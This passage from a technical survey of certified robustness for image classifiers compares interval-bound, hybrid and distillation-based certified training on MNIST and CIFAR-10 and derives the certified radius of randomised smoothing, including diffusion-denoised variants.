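For the convolutional network trained on the bound, the true robust accuracy must lie between 94.18% and 95.89%.

A certificate can be nearly useless on a network trained with a different certificate. Wong and Kolter's bound certifies only 1% of images on Raghunathan and colleagues' network, and their semidefinite bound certifies only 7% on the one-layer network trained with Wong and Kolter's method. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained the same architecture with PGD. That network had 89% accuracy under attack, but their bound certified far less. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a mismatch between training and verifier more than a lack of robustness.

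Wong and Kolter's training took about five hours on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training. Computing the bound requires a separate calculation for each input pixel and each unstable unit, so the amount of computation rises steeply with image and network size.

Their certificate can also detect attacks. Suppose the model classifies an image correctly, and an attacker alters the image within the limit to get a wrong answer. The original is within the same limit of the altered copy, so any attempt to prove that the answer is constant around the copy must fail. Rejecting every input without a proof would therefore catch all such attacks, but would also reject some harmless images.

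### Why looser bounds often train better

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained on plain interval bounds, which are usually much looser than straight-line bounds. They found that, with a suitable loss and schedule, the network adapts during training until its interval bounds are tight. Their method achieved better verified accuracy than more sophisticated methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It requires roughly as much computation as two forward passes, because it carries a midpoint and a width through each layer.

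The training schedule matters because an untrained network's interval bounds can be extremely wide. Gowal and colleagues started with the ordinary loss and an ε of zero, then gradually increased ε and the weight of the interval loss. Shi and colleagues later shortened this phase by choosing initial network weights that keep the intervals from growing too fast with depth.

It is surprising that training with a looser bound on the worst-case loss can produce a better network. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, summarise two explanations from earlier work. One is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth, and the other is that they make it discontinuous or overly sensitive to the weights.

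With the straight-line enclosure, a small change in the weights can make the bound jump. The enclosure's lower line is αv, and a common rule sets α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 otherwise. Take a unit with l = −0.100. If u is 0.101, then α = 1 and the lowest allowed output is −0.100. If a tiny weight update lowers u to 0.099, α becomes 0 and the lowest allowed output jumps to zero. A gradient step may therefore have a very different effect from the one expected from the gradient. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights because they have no such switch. Wong and Kolter's fixed choice of α = u/(u − l) also avoids this particular jump, so the jump cannot be the whole explanation.

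Training with looser bounds does not always give better results. CROWN-IBP, by Zhang and co-authors, uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final scores. In Mao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it certified 57.11% of images at ε = 2, compared with 55.99% for plain interval training. At ε = 8, it certified 32.59%, compared with 35.28% for plain interval training.

### Combining an attack with a bound

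Interval training greatly reduces clean accuracy, and PGD training produces networks that a verifier cannot certify. Several groups looked for a training loss between the two. In an early example from 2020, Balunović and Vechev enclosed the possible values of a hidden layer in a convex region and ran PGD inside that region.

SABR, by Müller and co-authors, uses PGD to find a damaging perturbation, then computes interval bounds over a small box around that point instead of over the whole allowed region. With ε = 8 and a box 0.4 times as large, the intervals start with a half-width of 3.2 levels rather than 8, so they stay much narrower in later layers. Most of the allowed region lies outside the box, but PGD places the box where the network is likely to fail.

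TAPS, by Mao and co-authors, instead splits the network, using interval bounds for the early layers and PGD for the later ones, so that the overestimate from the intervals and the underestimate from PGD partly cancel. STAPS does the same with SABR's small box.

The simplest hybrid is MTL-IBP, by De Palma and co-authors, which takes a weighted average:

loss = (1 − α) × PGD loss + α × interval loss.

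If the PGD loss on an image is 0.8 and the interval loss is 40, then α = 0.01 gives a combined loss of 0.79 + 0.40 = 1.19. Even with a small α, the interval loss therefore makes up about a third of the loss that training minimises.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, calls a loss expressive if it equals the attack's lower bound at α = 0 and the provable upper bound at α = 1, and rises continuously in between. A related loss, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the cross-entropy, rather than averaging the two losses afterwards.

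These mixtures may lie below the true worst-case loss, so a small training loss no longer proves that the network is robust. A branch-and-bound verifier, which can work with somewhat loose bounds, provides the proof after training. Hybrid training only has to produce a network that the verifier can certify.

Two methods from 2026 use a network trained against attacks as a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the certified network, the student, to have hidden features similar to the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT. This method replaces the PGD term in the weighted average with the KL divergence between the teacher's class probabilities on the unaltered image and the student's on a PGD example made against the student.

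The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 70% to the correct class and 10% to another, the student's scores for the two classes should differ by log 7, or about 1.95. Cross-entropy with the correct label, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother, but they do not test this explanation separately.

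### Certified training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods with common code and more careful tuning. All used a seven-layer convolutional network with ReLU units, which reaches a clean accuracy of 99.50% on MNIST and 91.27% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. The table gives their results, along with figures from Melis and colleagues for the two teacher-based methods and SortNet. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

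| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.47% / ≈0 | 99.43% / ≈0 | 88.67% / ≈0 | 78.71% / ≈0 |
| Interval bounds | 98.87% / 98.26% | 98.54% / 93.80% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94% / 98.21% | 98.48% / 93.90% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% |
| SABR | 99.08% / 98.40% | 98.66% / 93.68% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% |
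| TAPS | 99.16% / 98.52% | 98.56% / 93.95% | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% |
| STAPS | 99.11% / 98.47% | 98.74% / 93.64% | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18% / 98.37% | 98.74% / 93.90% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | – | – | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 99.25% / 98.53% | 98.85% / 93.98% | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| SortNet (different architecture) | 99.01% / 98.14% | 98.46% / 93.40% | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |

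The "≈0" for PGD training is based on weak evidence, since it means only that the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds per image. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 6% of the time. Xiao and colleagues certified 20.27% at ε = 8 for a PGD-trained network with additional penalties, so PGD training does not always result in a figure near zero. The certified networks in the table still do much better than 20.27%.

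On MNIST, certified training is the better defence. At ε = 0.3, several methods reach almost 94% certified accuracy, while attacks had already lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.00%. The network that Mao and colleagues trained with PGD scored 93.83% under AutoAttack, slightly below the certified accuracy of TAPS. Certified training lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

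The results are less favourable on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8, the network trained on intervals has 35.28% certified accuracy, close to the PGD-trained network's 35.93% under AutoAttack, but interval training lowered clean accuracy by 30 points. EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, scored 42.48% under AutoAttack on the same architecture.

Melis and colleagues compared each AD-CERT student with its own teacher, which shows more directly what certification costs.

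| Benchmark | Clean, teacher → student | AutoAttack, teacher → student | Certified, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 99.47% → 99.25% | 98.97% → 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 99.43% → 98.85% | 93.83% → 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2 | 88.67% → 79.21% | 72.41% → 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 73.55% → 53.69% | 41.99% → 36.69% | 35.84% |

At ε = 8, the student's accuracy is 20 points lower than the teacher's on clean images, but only five points lower under attack. In return, the upper and lower bounds on the student's true robust accuracy are less than one point apart. The verifier could confirm almost none of the teacher's 41.99% accuracy under attack.

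SortNet, by Zhang and co-authors, has the highest certified accuracy at ε = 8. Its architecture guarantees that no class score changes by more than the largest pixel change. If the correct class leads every other by more than 2ε, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction, and one forward pass is enough to prove this. At ε = 2, however, the best hybrids have a certified accuracy eight percentage points higher.

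### How much of the progress is tuning

Many differences in the table are tiny. At ε = 8, AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 0.32 points, or 32 test images, while sampling error is about half a point. Melis and colleagues also list 35.60% for AD-CERT in another table with the same settings. A method's rank can also depend on who tuned it, since CC-Dist's certified accuracy at ε = 2 was 59.80% when they retrained it with their own teacher, almost five points below the published 64.60%.

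Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tested this systematically in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one configuration of each can mislead. They gave four methods the same budget of 300 training runs per benchmark and searched for the best combinations of the two accuracies. The table lists the configurations they chose to compare with Mao and colleagues' results, again with clean accuracy first.

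| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 98.52% / 94.00% | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.94% / 93.25% | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| SABR | 98.75% / 93.55% | 80.15% / 64.44% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.66% / 93.73% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

On MNIST, plain interval training reaches 94.00%, two images more than AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, interval training certifies slightly more images than either hybrid but has lower clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger perturbation limits has stalled since interval training appeared.

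At ε = 2, the hybrids' clean accuracy is about 10 points higher than that of interval training, and their certified accuracy is over 8 points higher. This fits the way they work, because the verifier can make up for loose bounds by splitting cases when ε is small. A large ε produces too many cases, so training has to tighten the intervals anyway.

Better tuning also raised CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy at ε = 2 by more than three points and its clean accuracy by almost nine. At this ε, its partly tighter bounds clearly train better than plain intervals. The rule that looser bounds train better therefore holds mainly at larger ε, and weak tuning had made it seem more general.

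All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed common practice and chose settings by their results on the test set. When they chose settings on held-out training images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were worse for every method at ε = 2 and almost always at ε = 8. The proofs remain valid for the test images, but results on new images would probably be slightly worse.

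Testing also takes a lot of computation. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing how the methods compared, so the shorter limit is enough for choosing between them.

### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing takes a different route to a proof and places no conditions on the network's architecture. Training adds Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to each image and minimises the average of

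L(θ, x + η, y).

At test time, the smoothed classifier runs the network f on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) defines it as

F(x) = the class c that maximises Pr(f(x + η) = c).

The proof concerns F and uses only the size of the majority. Let p > 1/2 be the probability that f assigns class c to a noisy copy of x. The proof must bound how far the probability of c can fall when an attacker moves the image by δ, whose ℓ2 length is r.

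Noisy copies of the moved image follow the same bell-shaped distribution, shifted by r along δ. The ratio of the new density to the old depends only on the position along δ and increases in that direction. For a given p, the attack therefore does the most harm if the network outputs c exactly where this ratio is lowest, which is on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

The noise along δ has standard deviation σ. For the region on the near side of the boundary to have probability p, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the move, the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, so the probability of c is

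Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half as long as r is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

No other network with the same p can do worse, so the vote cannot change within R, regardless of the network's internals. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives a more general form, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common class and the runner-up. If nothing is known about the runner-up, p_B is replaced by its upper bound, 1 − p_A, and the two formulas agree.

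With σ = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is an ℓ2 distance of 0.32. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε moves it by ε√3,072, or about 55.4ε. The certificate therefore covers an ℓ∞ limit of only 0.32/55.4, or about 1.5 levels out of 255. It also covers some attacks that the usual ℓ∞ limit excludes, such as changing a single pixel value by 80 levels.

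### The price of a vote

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the certificate is statistical. *RRISE* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which runs the network on between 500 and 10,000 noisy copies of the input, counts the votes for the winning class, and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound, a lower limit on p that holds with a chosen confidence. If this limit exceeds one half, it goes into the formula for R.

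The number of copies limits the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.9993. With σ = 0.25, that gives a radius of 0.80, equivalent to an ℓ∞ limit of 3.7 levels. If only 500 copies are used and all agree, the radius is 0.55.

To cover the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8, the radius would have to be 1.74. With σ = 0.25, the network would have to err on fewer than two in a trillion noisy copies, which no practical sample could confirm. With σ = 0.5, about 27,000 unanimous votes would be enough, but the noise on each pixel value would typically be 128 levels out of 255, and few photographs remain recognisable enough for such agreement. De Palma notes that randomised smoothing works best under ℓ2 limits, and these requirements make it a poor match for the ℓ∞ benchmarks.

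### Noise is not an adversary

The formula holds for any network, but R is large only if the network's predictions are consistent under noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls sharply when the network is trained only on clean images. Augmenting the training data with noise is therefore essential to the method.

Training on random noise is data augmentation, but it is not adversarial, because the noise comes from a fixed distribution rather than a search for a direction that harms the model. Its certificates are therefore not evidence for training on FGSM or PGD examples. They also do not contradict Goodfellow and colleagues' results for random noise, because the proof applies only to a vote over thousands of noisy copies of the input at test time, not to a single answer from the network.

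Salman and co-authors extended this method with min-max training of the smoothed classifier. They estimate the smoothed classifier's probability for the correct class by averaging the network's probabilities over several noisy copies of the image, and use PGD to find an ℓ2 perturbation that lowers this average. The network then trains on noisy versions of the perturbed image. Each attack step needs a gradient for every noisy copy, so ten steps with eight copies take 80 gradient computations per image before the weight update.

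The certificate remains valid even if the attack used in training misses the worst perturbation. Adversarial training helps only by raising p, the top class's share of the votes under noise. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.97 at σ = 0.25 increases the certified radius from 0.32 to 0.47. On CIFAR-10, Salman and co-authors reported higher certified accuracy than Cohen and co-authors did with noise alone at the same radii. This is better evidence for min-max training than for augmentation, because the improvement came from a search against the current model. The result holds under ℓ2 rather than ℓ∞.

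### Removing the noise before classification

A diffusion model can already turn a noisy image into a clean one, so Carlini and co-authors placed one in front of an ordinary classifier. The two together count as the network f in the proof, so the formula for R still applies. The classifier then needs no noise training of its own, although each vote also requires a run of the diffusion model.

Denoised images can differ from the photographs on which the classifier trained. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this by making the classifier robust to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Methods without a denoiser were still better at radii up to 0.50 (an ℓ∞ limit of about 2.3 levels), but beyond that their accuracy fell faster than that of diffusion-based smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser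 therefore helps mainly with larger ℓ2 perturbations.

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapt the denoising to each image in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, so the certificate must account for the information that each step takes from the input. They treat the steps as a sequence of differentially private mechanisms, each of which limits how much a small change to the input can alter the output, and add up these limits. With one way of guiding the diffusion model, this improved both clean accuracy and certified ℓ2 accuracy on ImageNet.
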